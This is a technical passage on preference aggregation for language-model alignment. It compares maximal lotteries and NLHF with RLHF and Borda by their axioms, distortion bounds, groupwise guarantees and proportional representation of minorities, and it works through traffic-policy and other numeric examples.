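Each response beats the next and y4 beats y1, so all four are in the Smith set. But the only maximal lottery gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. It never gives y4, because y3 does equally well against y1 and y2 and also beats y4. The lottery wins 56% of comparisons with a rival that always gives y4.

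For a similar reason, a maximal lottery never gives a response z if everyone prefers some other response y to z. Response y does at least as well as z against every response, and strictly better against z itself. If the lottery sometimes gave z, z would tie with the lottery, so y would beat the lottery, which is impossible because no response beats a maximal lottery.

### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

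Many voting rules choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so this property doesn't distinguish maximal lotteries from other rules. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016) proved that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that satisfies two consistency axioms and some technical conditions. No rule that doesn't randomise can satisfy both axioms.

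The first axiom says that if the same lottery is right for each of two separate groups of people, it must also be right for the two groups together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined margins are a weighted average of each group's margins, so a lottery with no negative expected margin in either group has none in the combined group. If a developer found that one mixture was unbeatable in each of several countries, it would also be unbeatable when the countries were pooled.

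The second axiom, composition consistency, concerns groups of similar responses. Suppose the policy can recommend no change in two ways, permanently or with a review next year, and everybody ranks these two versions next to each other. The lottery gave the single version 40%, so it must give the two versions 40% in total. It must divide that 40% between them as it would if they were the only two responses. If 60% of people prefer the version with a review, that version gets the whole 40%.

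An Arrow-type theorem gives another argument for maximal lotteries. Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2020), whose work Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise, instead considered rankings of lotteries. They showed that if people's preferences over lotteries have a certain mathematical form, exactly one rule treats everyone equally, respects unanimous preferences and is independent of irrelevant alternatives. That rule ranks a maximal lottery first.

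Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the collective ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's preferences over the responses in those lotteries. Removing a response can still change the chosen policy. In the traffic example, the policy recommends cheaper buses only 10% of the time. If we remove that response, the maximal lottery always recommends no change, because a majority prefers no change to the charge. The probability of recommending the charge falls from 50% to zero.

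The theorem also assumes that people compare two policies as the definition of a maximal lottery does, by how often each gives the better outcome. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* points out that someone who compared gambles this way would take a 60% chance of $101 over a certain $100. Most people would not, so the theorem is a weaker argument for maximal lotteries when a wrong answer would seriously harm some people.

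### Copies and near-copies

Maximal lotteries satisfy composition consistency, so adding an exact copy of a response does not change the probabilities of the other responses. If the traffic data contain two wordings of y3 and people are indifferent between them, the maximal lottery gives y1 50% of the time, y2 10% of the time and the two wordings 40% between them. Under the Borda count and preference matching, the same extra wording changed the result.

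But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose the only responses are the charge and cheaper buses, and 50.1% of people prefer the charge, so the lottery always recommends it. Now add a slightly better wording of the bus proposal, which a bare majority prefers to the old wording and 50.1% prefer to the charge. The new wording is a Condorcet winner, so the lottery always recommends buses. The policy would switch completely however small we made both majorities.

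However, the switch has little effect on the win rate, so a developer who never noticed the near-copy would lose almost nothing by that measure. Suppose a near-copy's margin against each other response, including the original, is within one point of the original's. The old lottery then has an expected margin of at least −1 point against the near-copy, which is a win rate of at least 49.5%. People who care about which policy the model recommends might still object that a change of wording decided it.

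### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, NLHF penalises both players for departing from the reference policy. The game then has exactly one equilibrium π*, which satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for RLHF with a different reward, which is now the response's win rate against the trained policy itself. The next table shows the equilibrium for the traffic example with a uniform reference policy.

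| τ | y1 | y2 | y3 | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 24% | 25% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 11% | 37% | 49.7% |
| Close to zero | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

As τ falls, the NLHF policy approaches the maximal lottery, whereas the RLHF policy approaches one that always gives y1. With a large τ, NLHF does almost nothing to stop other policies from beating its own. Values of τ aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because a win rate lies between zero and one, while a reward can be any number.

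The penalty weakens some axioms more than others. It leaves a positive probability on every response the reference policy can give, so Condorcet consistency, Smith consistency and respect for unanimous preferences all fail in the strict sense. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner and everyone prefers red to green. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium gives blue only 64% of the time, and still gives red 31% and green 5%.

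Consistency across groups still holds. If two groups have the same equilibrium, the formula implies that each response has the same win rate against it in both groups, so the combined population has that equilibrium too. Adding exact copies of a response is also harmless if the copies split the original's reference probability. But if the reference policy gives an idea more often because the idea can be worded in more ways, the trained policy will too.

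The unbeatable policy becomes unbeatable only among rivals that stay close to the reference policy. At the equilibrium, the win rate against any rival q is at least

½ + τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − τ · KL(q ‖ π_ref)

A rival can therefore have a win rate above one half only if it departs further from the reference policy than π* does.

In return, the penalty makes the policy more stable. Without it, a tiny change in people's preferences can move the lottery from one pure policy to another, as the near-copy did. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a class of smooth and strongly convex penalties, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. Estimation errors therefore can't change the policy abruptly, but this limit is loose when the penalty is weak.

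### Does the payoff have to be the win rate?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each pair's win rate P(y ≻ z) with Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) and ask which functions Ψ preserve the properties above. Ordinary NLHF uses Ψ(t) = t. Another natural choice is the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), which equals the difference in reward between the two responses when the Bradley–Terry model is accurate. Their results assume no ties, and those in the last two rows also assume that Ψ has no jump at one half.

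| Property | What Ψ must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above one half, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Never gives a response from outside the Smith set | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

The first condition is weak, but it is enough. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner scores at least Ψ(½) against any policy, and every other policy scores less than Ψ(½) against it. This argument doesn't depend on the size of each majority.

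The second condition rules out some reasonable-looking payoffs, such as the square root of the win rate. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of two-thirds, and a fourth loses to each of them by 49.5% to 50.5%. With the square root as the payoff, the best policy is always to give the fourth response, even though a majority prefers each of the others to it. Under the square root, a heavy loss lowers the payoff more than a big win raises it, so a response that always gets close to half is worth more than a mixture that sometimes wins and sometimes loses by two to one.

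The third condition makes one player's gain equal the other's loss again, so the game is symmetric. The log-odds satisfy this condition. With the log-odds as the payoff, the traffic mixture is 51% y1, 9% y2 and 40% y3, which is very close to the maximal lottery.

Shi and colleagues are interested in these functions partly because a trained preference model never predicts people's preferences exactly, so its predictions act like a distorted payoff. They observe that several preference models in use don't ensure that the predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one, which can break Smith consistency. For example, a model that overrates whichever response comes first by five percentage points would predict 53% for a response that only 48% of people prefer, and even Condorcet consistency could fail. In this simple case, the developer can remove the error by averaging the model's predictions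 for that response over both orders.

A model only has to get the majority preference right for each pair to find a Condorcet winner, and Shi and colleagues describe their findings as evidence that game-theoretic training is therefore robust. But this is not enough to find an unbeatable mixture. Suppose a developer keeps only the majority's answer for each pair, as many do for reward models, and trains a preference model on the results. The payoff is then one for a win and zero for a loss. Shi and colleagues show that this payoff is Smith consistent, but in the traffic example it produces an even split between the three responses, which loses to always giving y1.

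Which mixture is unbeatable depends on the sizes of the majorities, but small errors in estimating them do limited harm. If every predicted share is within three percentage points of the true share, a policy with a predicted win rate of at least 50% against every rival has a true win rate of at least 47% against every rival.

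## How much user satisfaction does each method guarantee?

A policy that no rival can beat may still give people much less than they could have had, as when the robot bought Ann a basket of fruit. Distortion measures how large such losses can get. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers, so a method with a distortion of two always delivers at least half of the best achievable average.

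If each person gives one anonymous comparison, NLHF has the lowest distortion any method can achieve. RLHF's distortion can be far higher, especially when the responses people compared differ greatly from the ones the model tends to give.

### Users who choose imperfectly

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapts the idea of distortion from voting theory. In its model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A user with utilities u(y) and u(z) chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where a higher β means users choose the response they prefer more reliably. At β = 5, users who get 1 from one response and 0 from the other choose the better one 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, they choose the better one 62% of the time.

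Each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model, but RLHF fits a single model to all users. In the basic version, each user compares one pair of responses, and the labels are anonymous.

Win rates give too little weight to strong preferences, because σ flattens out as the difference in utility grows. At β = 5, ten users who each gain 0.1 from a response move its win rate about 2.5 times as much as one user who gains 1, although the total gain is the same. If the chance of choosing y rose linearly with the difference in utility, win rates would reveal differences in average utility exactly.

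### Why NLHF's distortion is about β/2

The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines. Let U(y) be the average utility of response y, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, which is the average slope of σ between 0 and β. The linearisation lemma is

P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ β · (U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(z))

The proof starts with a single user. If the user gets at least as much utility from y as from z, σ lies on or below its tangent at zero, which has slope ¼, so the left-hand side is at most β(u(y) − u(z))/4. If the user gets less from y, σ lies on or below the line joining its values at −β and 0, so the left-hand side is at most βℓ(u(y) − u(z)). Since ℓ is at most ¼, both bounds are at most β(u(y)/4 − ℓu(z)). This expression is linear in the utilities, so averaging over all users gives the lemma.

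Now let π be a maximal lottery and let y* be the response with the highest average utility. The lottery has a win rate of at least one half against always giving y*, so

0 ≤ P(π ≻ y*) − ½ ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(y*))

Rearranging gives

U(y*) / U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so NLHF delivers at least 39% of the best possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6, the value at which users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

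The 39% guarantee means less if every user gets some value from every response. For example, if every response gives every user a satisfaction of at least 0.5 out of 1, any policy achieves at least half of the best possible average, so the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the win rates are known. If they are estimated from a finite number of users, the proven error becomes small only when the number of users is much larger than 1/p², where p is the rarest response's share of the data. For 1,000 equally common responses, that means well over a million users.

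### No method can do better from one comparison each

Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 responses, one of which is special. A minority of 19.9% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from the special response and 0 from each of the others. The other 80.1% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits users 50–50.

The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and every other response has 0.080. But the comparisons would look the same whichever response was special, so no method can do better than guessing. Guessing gives an average utility of about 0.081, and the best policy gives 2.4 times as much. With more responses and a smaller utility in place of 0.1, the ratio approaches the 2.5 that NLHF guarantees.

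This argument depends on each person giving only one label. If people compared several pairs, a method could detect that the same people kept choosing the special response. For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others. Fully optimised RLHF qualifies because such a response has a below-average Borda score, and NLHF qualifies because a maximal lottery never selects it.

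Collecting slightly richer data may therefore help more than changing the training method. With one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell whether a population is indifferent between two responses or bitterly split over them. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person, under mild conditions, reveal the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue goals besides the average, such as avoiding responses that please half the public at the expense of the rest.

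### RLHF without a KL penalty

A fully optimised RLHF policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score. The proof of its upper bound uses the lemma twice. First, the average Borda score is one half, so the winning response scores at least one half, and the lemma limits how much worse it can be than an average response in the data. Second, the winning response scores at least as high as y*, so the lemma limits how much better y* can be. Combining these two limits gives the square of NLHF's bound.

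Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for Borda that is always above NLHF's bound and approaches β when β is large. Their formulas give the following values.

| β | Chance of choosing 1 over 0 | NLHF's distortion | Borda's is at least | Borda's is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

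Noisier choices give better guarantees because the noise carries information about how strongly people feel. When β is small, all the methods have close to perfect guarantees.

An example based on the lower-bound proof shows where Borda loses. Let β = 5 and consider three responses.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
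| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | Just over 0.01 |

A tiny majority prefers c to b, so c gets the highest Borda score if nearly all the responses in the comparison data are b. Yet a gives people 3.5 times as much satisfaction as c on average. Response a also ties with b and beats c, so always giving a is a maximal lottery. RLHF chose the wrong response here, and a developer could fix that without randomising.

### RLHF with a KL penalty

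With a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The fair comparison is now with the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than RLHF's policy is. The example in the proof needs only three responses. Here is a version with β = 5, where the responses are again called a, b and c.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
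| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Response c beats both of the others in nearly all comparisons. Response b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, because a minority love it, while a wins only 3.2%. But 71% of people would choose a over b.

Suppose 99% of the responses in the comparison data are c, with a and b making up 0.5% each. Almost every comparison involving a or b is then against c, so b gets a slightly higher Borda score than a and therefore a higher reward. The reward model is wrong about a and b because people hardly ever compared them with each other.

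This would do no harm if the model could give c. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b almost half the time each and c almost never. The KL penalty then keeps c rare, so training can in effect only shift probability between a and b. As optimisation strengthens within that limit, RLHF moves towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though a's is 0.194, or 6.5 times as high.

As β grows, a smaller minority is enough to put b ahead of a. In the version Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, the minority at β = 10 is 0.045% of users, and a is about 220 times as good as b. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this model.

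NLHF avoids the problem because its win rates include the direct comparison between a and b, however rarely people made it. The proof of its bound is almost unchanged, since the trained policy has a win rate of at least one half against every policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as it is, including the one with the highest average utility. So the bound of 2.5 at β = 5 holds for any reference policy, any KL weight and any mix of comparisons in which every pair appears.

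This guarantee is less valuable when τ is large, though, because the trained policy then stays near the reference policy and the guarantee compares it only with other policies that do the same. By that standard, a method that never changed the reference policy would have a distortion of one, the best possible.

### How much does the comparison data matter?

The exponential example depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. If the responses in the data had come from the reference policy, nearly all of them would have been a or b. People would have compared those two directly, and a would have received the higher reward.

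The mismatch must also be enormous. In the example with β = 5, for RLHF to give b ten times as often as a while giving c less than 1% of the time, the reference policy must give c with a probability below about 10^(−70). Individual long texts often have probabilities that low, but here the total probability of all wordings of c must be that low.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data and the reference policy match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, largely answered this for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. In a representative range of KL weights, the distortion is proportional to βB, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference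 policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, the best possible rate.

Because B is a logarithm, moderate mismatches cause limited loss. In the example with β = 5, B is at least 160. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents this as a reason to use RLHF.

That fairly corrects the claim that RLHF fails exponentially, but it doesn't make the two methods equal. The earlier lower bound of about β for ordinary RLHF still applies when the distributions match, so at large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice NLHF's.

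How developers pair responses can matter even more. The results so far assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any β if the choice of one response affects the choice of the other.

A chain of responses shows how this can happen. Each response has its own group of fans, who get a utility of 1 from it, 0.5 from the next response in the chain and 0 from all the others. Let β = 5, and make each group slightly less than 86% of the combined size of the two groups before it. Every response then narrowly beats the next one, but the next one's average utility is about 45% higher. If developers collect almost all their comparisons between neighbours in the chain, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the first response the highest reward. The response ten steps later has about 40 times the first one's average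 utility, and a longer chain makes the loss larger.

This is also a concern for leaderboards such as LMArena's, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to people's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. Their theorem shows that a large error is possible but doesn't establish whether the site's rankings contain one.

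### How much of the gain comes from randomising?

If a developer knew everyone's utilities, randomising would never raise the average utility, just as it never raises the average reward. Randomising is useful when the developer doesn't know how strongly people feel, because it limits the possible loss in average utility.

In the traffic example, suppose for simplicity that people always choose the response they prefer. The rankings are then compatible with many utilities, two of which are shown here.

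| | 45% of people | 30% of people | 25% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If supporters of the charge care most** | | | | |
| y1, the charge | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| y2, cheaper buses | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.105 |
| y3, no change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| **If opponents of the charge care most** | | | | |
| y1, the charge | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.115 |
| y2, cheaper buses | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.345 |
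| y3, no change | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.520 |

Fully optimised RLHF always gives y1, which is the best policy in the first case, but in the second case the best policy gives 4.5 times as much satisfaction. The maximal lottery gives a satisfaction of 0.28 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, and the best policy gives about 1.7 times as much in both. People whose opponents care little about the issue would do better without the lottery, but we can't tell from the comparisons which case is real.

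Randomising makes a big difference in the classical theory of distortion, where people report their rankings without noise. If there are m responses and each person's utilities add up to one, the best deterministic rule has a distortion that grows like m². Plurality, which picks the most common first choice, achieves this rate. At least 1/m of people rank the winner first, and each of them gets utility of at least 1/m from it, so the average utility is at least 1/m². Borda and every deterministic rule that always picks the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. For randomised rules, the lower bound on distortion grows only like √m. With 100 responses, and ignoring constants, this bound is 10, compared with a distortion of 10,000 for the best deterministic rule.

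The gap is smaller in metric distortion, which treats people and responses as points in space and measures dissatisfaction by distance. Gölz and colleagues note that many natural rules then have a distortion that doesn't grow with the number of responses. But this setting rules out many patterns of taste. If one person is close to two responses, anyone else who is close to one of them must be fairly close to the other too.

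Randomising still helps in the metric setting. Suppose half the public prefers y and half prefers z, and a deterministic rule picks y. Perhaps those who prefer y are almost exactly halfway between the two responses, while those who prefer z are right at z. If y and z are one unit apart, the average distance is about 0.75 from y and 0.25 from z, so the rule's average distance is about three times the minimum. The same could happen with the positions reversed if the rule picked z. A coin flip has an average distance of 0.5, which is about twice the minimum.

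When individual choices are noisy, a deterministic rule no longer has to get worse as responses are added. If there are no exact ties between pairs, the winner under Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, either beats y* or beats some response that beats y*. Otherwise y* would beat the winner and everything the winner beats, so y* would have the higher score. Satisfaction falls by at most a factor of 1/(4ℓ) with each step from y* to the winner, so Copeland's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, or 6.4 at β = 5. Borda has the same upper bound.

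At β = 5, randomising improves the guarantee from 6.4 to 2.5 at most. It makes no difference when there is a Condorcet winner, because the maximal lottery then always picks that winner. It remains unclear how much a deterministic rule must lose when there is a cycle, since 6.4 is only an upper bound.

The exponential failure of RLHF comes from the reward model's inaccurate scores for a and b, not from determinism. RLHF produces a mixed policy in that example, and always giving a would have been much better. NLHF does better because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

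### Guarantees for groups

NLHF's bound applies to the average over the whole population, so a particular group may get much less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups that the developer specifies in advance, such as users with certain settings or custom instructions. This requires giving the model each user's groups both during training and when it responds.

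If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately on each one. Overlapping groups are harder because a user who belongs to several groups still gets only one policy. Treating every combination of groups separately could require 2^K policies for K groups, some with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, maintains a policy for each group. It combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to and updates those policies after each comparison.

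With enough data, GLHF's distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ) in every group at once, measured against that group's best single policy. The number of users required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The developer can reduce the data needed by choosing pairs that include a response the current policy is likely to give. For 100 responses, this reduces one factor in the proven data requirement from 4,950 to 99.

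The worst-case bound can't be improved if group membership is unrelated to what people want. But Brodkey and colleagues prove a much better one for groups whose members agree. Let W be the average utility of the best single policy for a group, and let R be the extra utility its members would get on average if each received their own favourite response. With enough data, GLHF delivers at least

W − (1/(4ℓ) − 1) · R

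At β = 5, if W is 0.80 and R is 0.05, the bound is about 0.72, or 90% of the best possible average instead of 39%. The proof uses only the fact that, on average, the group doesn't prefer any fixed policy to the trained one, so the bound also applies to ordinary NLHF, where the whole population is a single group.

When users disagree, knowing which group each user belongs to can also make it possible to achieve a higher average utility than any policy that treats all users alike. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Any single policy, randomised or not, has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its preferred response achieves 1.

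Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for sharp choices. This suggests that typical losses may be modest, though tastes in coffee are weak evidence about disputed public questions.

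## Does the equilibrium mixture represent minorities?

NLHF doesn't guarantee minorities any share of the answers. Its equilibrium is mixed only when there is no Condorcet winner, and even then the probabilities depend on the margins between responses, not on how many people favour each one.

A mixed policy may still never give the response that a large minority wants. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents NLHF as a way of preserving minority preferences without added regularisation, but its theorem only establishes the conditions under which the equilibrium is mixed.

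### What minorities receive

If 51% of people prefer one response to all others, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response. NLHF then represents the other 49% no better than fully optimised RLHF, which gives the same response if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The winning response may not have many supporters either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of population in which every response has nearly the same number of supporters. Suppose there are ten responses. One is the first choice of 11% of people, another of 9%, and the other eight of 10% each. Each group of supporters is evenly split between any two of the other nine responses. The response with 11% then beats one rival by 51% to 49% and the rest by 50.5% to 49.5%. NLHF always gives that response, so 89% of people never see their first choice.

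A cycle does produce a mixture, but the probabilities aren't proportional to each response's support. In the traffic example, 30% of people rank cheaper buses (y2) first, but that response appears 10% of the time. No change (y3) is the first choice of only 25%, yet it appears 40% of the time. The lottery sets the probability of y2 by the margin between the other two responses, which doesn't measure support for cheaper buses.

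### Could a different payoff make the equilibrium proportional?

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't solve this problem in general. Their target is the preference-matching policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. In RLHF, an entropy bonus makes this policy optimal, but the theorem concerns games without one.

Let π_i be the target probability of response i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who prefer i to j is π_i / (π_i + π_j), so comparisons between two responses reveal only the ratio of their target probabilities. The theorem therefore makes these assumptions about the payoff:

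- If both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
- If the first player gives i and the second gives a different response j, the payoff is f(π_i / π_j), where f is a smooth function.
- C and f don't depend on the target or on the number of responses, n.

No payoff of this kind makes the target the only equilibrium policy for every target with positive probabilities. Uniqueness matters because a constant payoff would make every policy an equilibrium, including the target.

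The proof starts by supposing that a suitable payoff exists. For the equilibrium to be unique, the target must earn the same expected payoff t against every response j, or we could adjust the target slightly and still have an equilibrium. So for every j,

C · π_j + Σ_{i≠j} π_i · f(π_i / π_j) = t

Now take at least five responses and move a little probability from one to another. The equations for any two of the untouched responses must change by the same amount. This forces f to have the form f(x) = a/x + b, and substituting it gives

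b + (C + (n − 1) · a − b) · π_j = t

The left-hand side must be the same for every j, so b must equal C + (n − 1) · a. But a, b and C can't depend on n, so a must be zero. Then f equals C everywhere, the payoff is constant, and the equilibrium isn't unique.

(The published proof takes a limit that need not exist if f contains a logarithm, as the log-odds payoff does. The theorem survives, because a logarithm would add a multiple of log π_j to the left-hand side, and no other term could cancel it.)

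A solution exists if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses. The first player receives n − 1 when the two responses match, and otherwise loses the odds that people prefer the opponent's response. With two responses, if 70% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium gives it exactly 70% of the time. But if the developer wrongly set n to 1,000, the equilibrium would be almost an even split. For a language model, n is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and unknown.

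The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which Shi and colleagues leave for future work. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that if the payoff is a difference in rewards, the penalised game has the same solution as RLHF with those rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are such a difference, so if they are the payoff, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, the solution is the preference-matching policy. The impossibility therefore doesn't hold for every penalised game. This example isn't practical, though, because a uniform reference policy over all texts would produce mostly nonsense.

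A harder problem is that preference matching has no agreed definition when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, as it is for every population with a Condorcet cycle.

### Inferring support from comparisons

One definition of proportionality that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model is to draw a person at random and give that person's first choice. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. In the traffic example, it gives y1 with probability 45%, y2 with 30% and y3 with 25%.

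However, pairwise comparisons don't always reveal people's first choices. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, a third of people rank a over b over c, a third rank b over a over c, and a third rank c over a over b. In the second, two-thirds rank a over b over c, and a third rank c over b over a. In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c. But b is the first choice of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

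Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit on each response's support. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate against any single rival. If u(y) is that lowest win rate, their policy is

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z)

In the traffic example, the lowest win rates are 45%, 30% and 25%. They add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares of first choices, and the policy is exactly proportional. In the example with two possible populations, the lowest win rates are two-thirds, one-third and one-third, which give a policy of 50% a, 25% b and 25% c. Whichever population is the real one, every group gets its favourite at least 75% as often as its size would justify.

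In general, each group gets at least 1 / Σ u(z) of its proportional share. Developers can calculate this fraction from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. In simulations with 20 responses and 1,000 people whose tastes varied substantially, the fraction averaged 34%.

The guarantee can be much weaker with many responses. Suppose there are M responses and people split 50–50 on every pair. The data then favour no response, so a cautious method gives each one 1/M of the time. But half of the public might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. The first half would then get their favourite 1/M of the time, when a proportional share would be half the time. That is a fraction 2/M of their proportional share, or 2% with 100 responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a better fraction for every population.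 Their rule achieves this limit because the lowest win rates of any two responses add up to at most one, so those of all M responses add up to at most M/2.

Near-copies distort the proportions too. If the traffic data contain two wordings of y3 and people are indifferent between them, each wording has a lowest win rate of 25%. The policy then recommends no change 40% of the time instead of 25%. Maximal lotteries don't have this problem with exact copies.

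### Majorities and manipulation

No policy can be both proportional in this sense and Condorcet consistent. If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, Condorcet consistency requires the policy to give that response every time, but even the weakest version of proportionality requires it to give the other response sometimes. In the traffic example, the proportional policy has a worst-case win rate of 45%, the same as a policy that always recommends the charge.

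Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by multiplying each u(y) by e^(s · u(y)), where s is zero or more, before dividing by the total. At s = 0, the policy is the original one. As s grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the response whose lowest win rate is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the traffic example, s = 10 gives 82% y1, 12% y2 and 6% y3.

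The proportional rule loses some comparisons, but it is harder to manipulate. Suppose three responses, a, b and c, are the first choices of 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of people, and each group is evenly split between the other two responses. NLHF always gives a. If the supporters of c all pretend to prefer b to a, they create a cycle in which b easily beats a, a narrowly beats c, and c narrowly beats b. NLHF then gives c 94% of the time. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises c's probability only from 33% to 37%.

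Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. This bound is loose, since it would let 30% of people control 65% of the answers. A tighter version that uses the lowest win rates shows that no single group in the traffic example can gain by lying.

The rule also avoids an oddity of maximal lotteries, which can make a response less likely when people move it up their rankings. This can't happen under the rule because moving a response up can't lower its own lowest win rate or raise any other response's.

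### How well does proportional training work?

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided its probability under the policy by the share of people who ranked it first, and they used the lowest of these ratios to measure proportionality. The lowest ratio is one if the policy is exactly proportional.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
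|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0.49 |

These rankings came from real people, and the result is clear evidence that an equilibrium can ignore some groups completely. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite film gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and about 0.1 under the proportional rule with s = 1.

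The evidence from language models is weaker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained to answer questions about favourite colours from the preferences of 1,000 simulated people. With the proportional method, the model gave every colour some probability, but the worst-served group saw its favourite only 9% as often as it should have, a ratio of 0.09. The lowest ratio with DPO was zero. The proportional method's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO.

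Kim and colleagues also tested a dataset of 52,000 general instructions with two simulated groups, one four times the size of the other. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the lowest ratio was 0.14 for the proportional method and 0.13 for DPO. When one group wanted a friendly style and the other an unfriendly one, the lowest ratios were 0.50 and 0.38. With only two possible responses, the rule should in theory be exactly proportional, so most of the shortfall must come from the training or the measurement. They note that using GPT-4.1 to classify the trained model's responses added noise that obscured how s trades proportionality against win rate. They describe the experiments as initial evidence that the method scales. That is fair, but the tests provide little evidence that it makes language models proportional.

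### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang propose a method that also uses pairwise preferences but has no opponent. They criticise NLHF as pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible rival. Their alternative, Markov chain from human feedback (MCHF), starts with a response from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces it. If the current response is x, the chance that the next one is y is proportional to

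π_ref(y) · e^(U(x, y))

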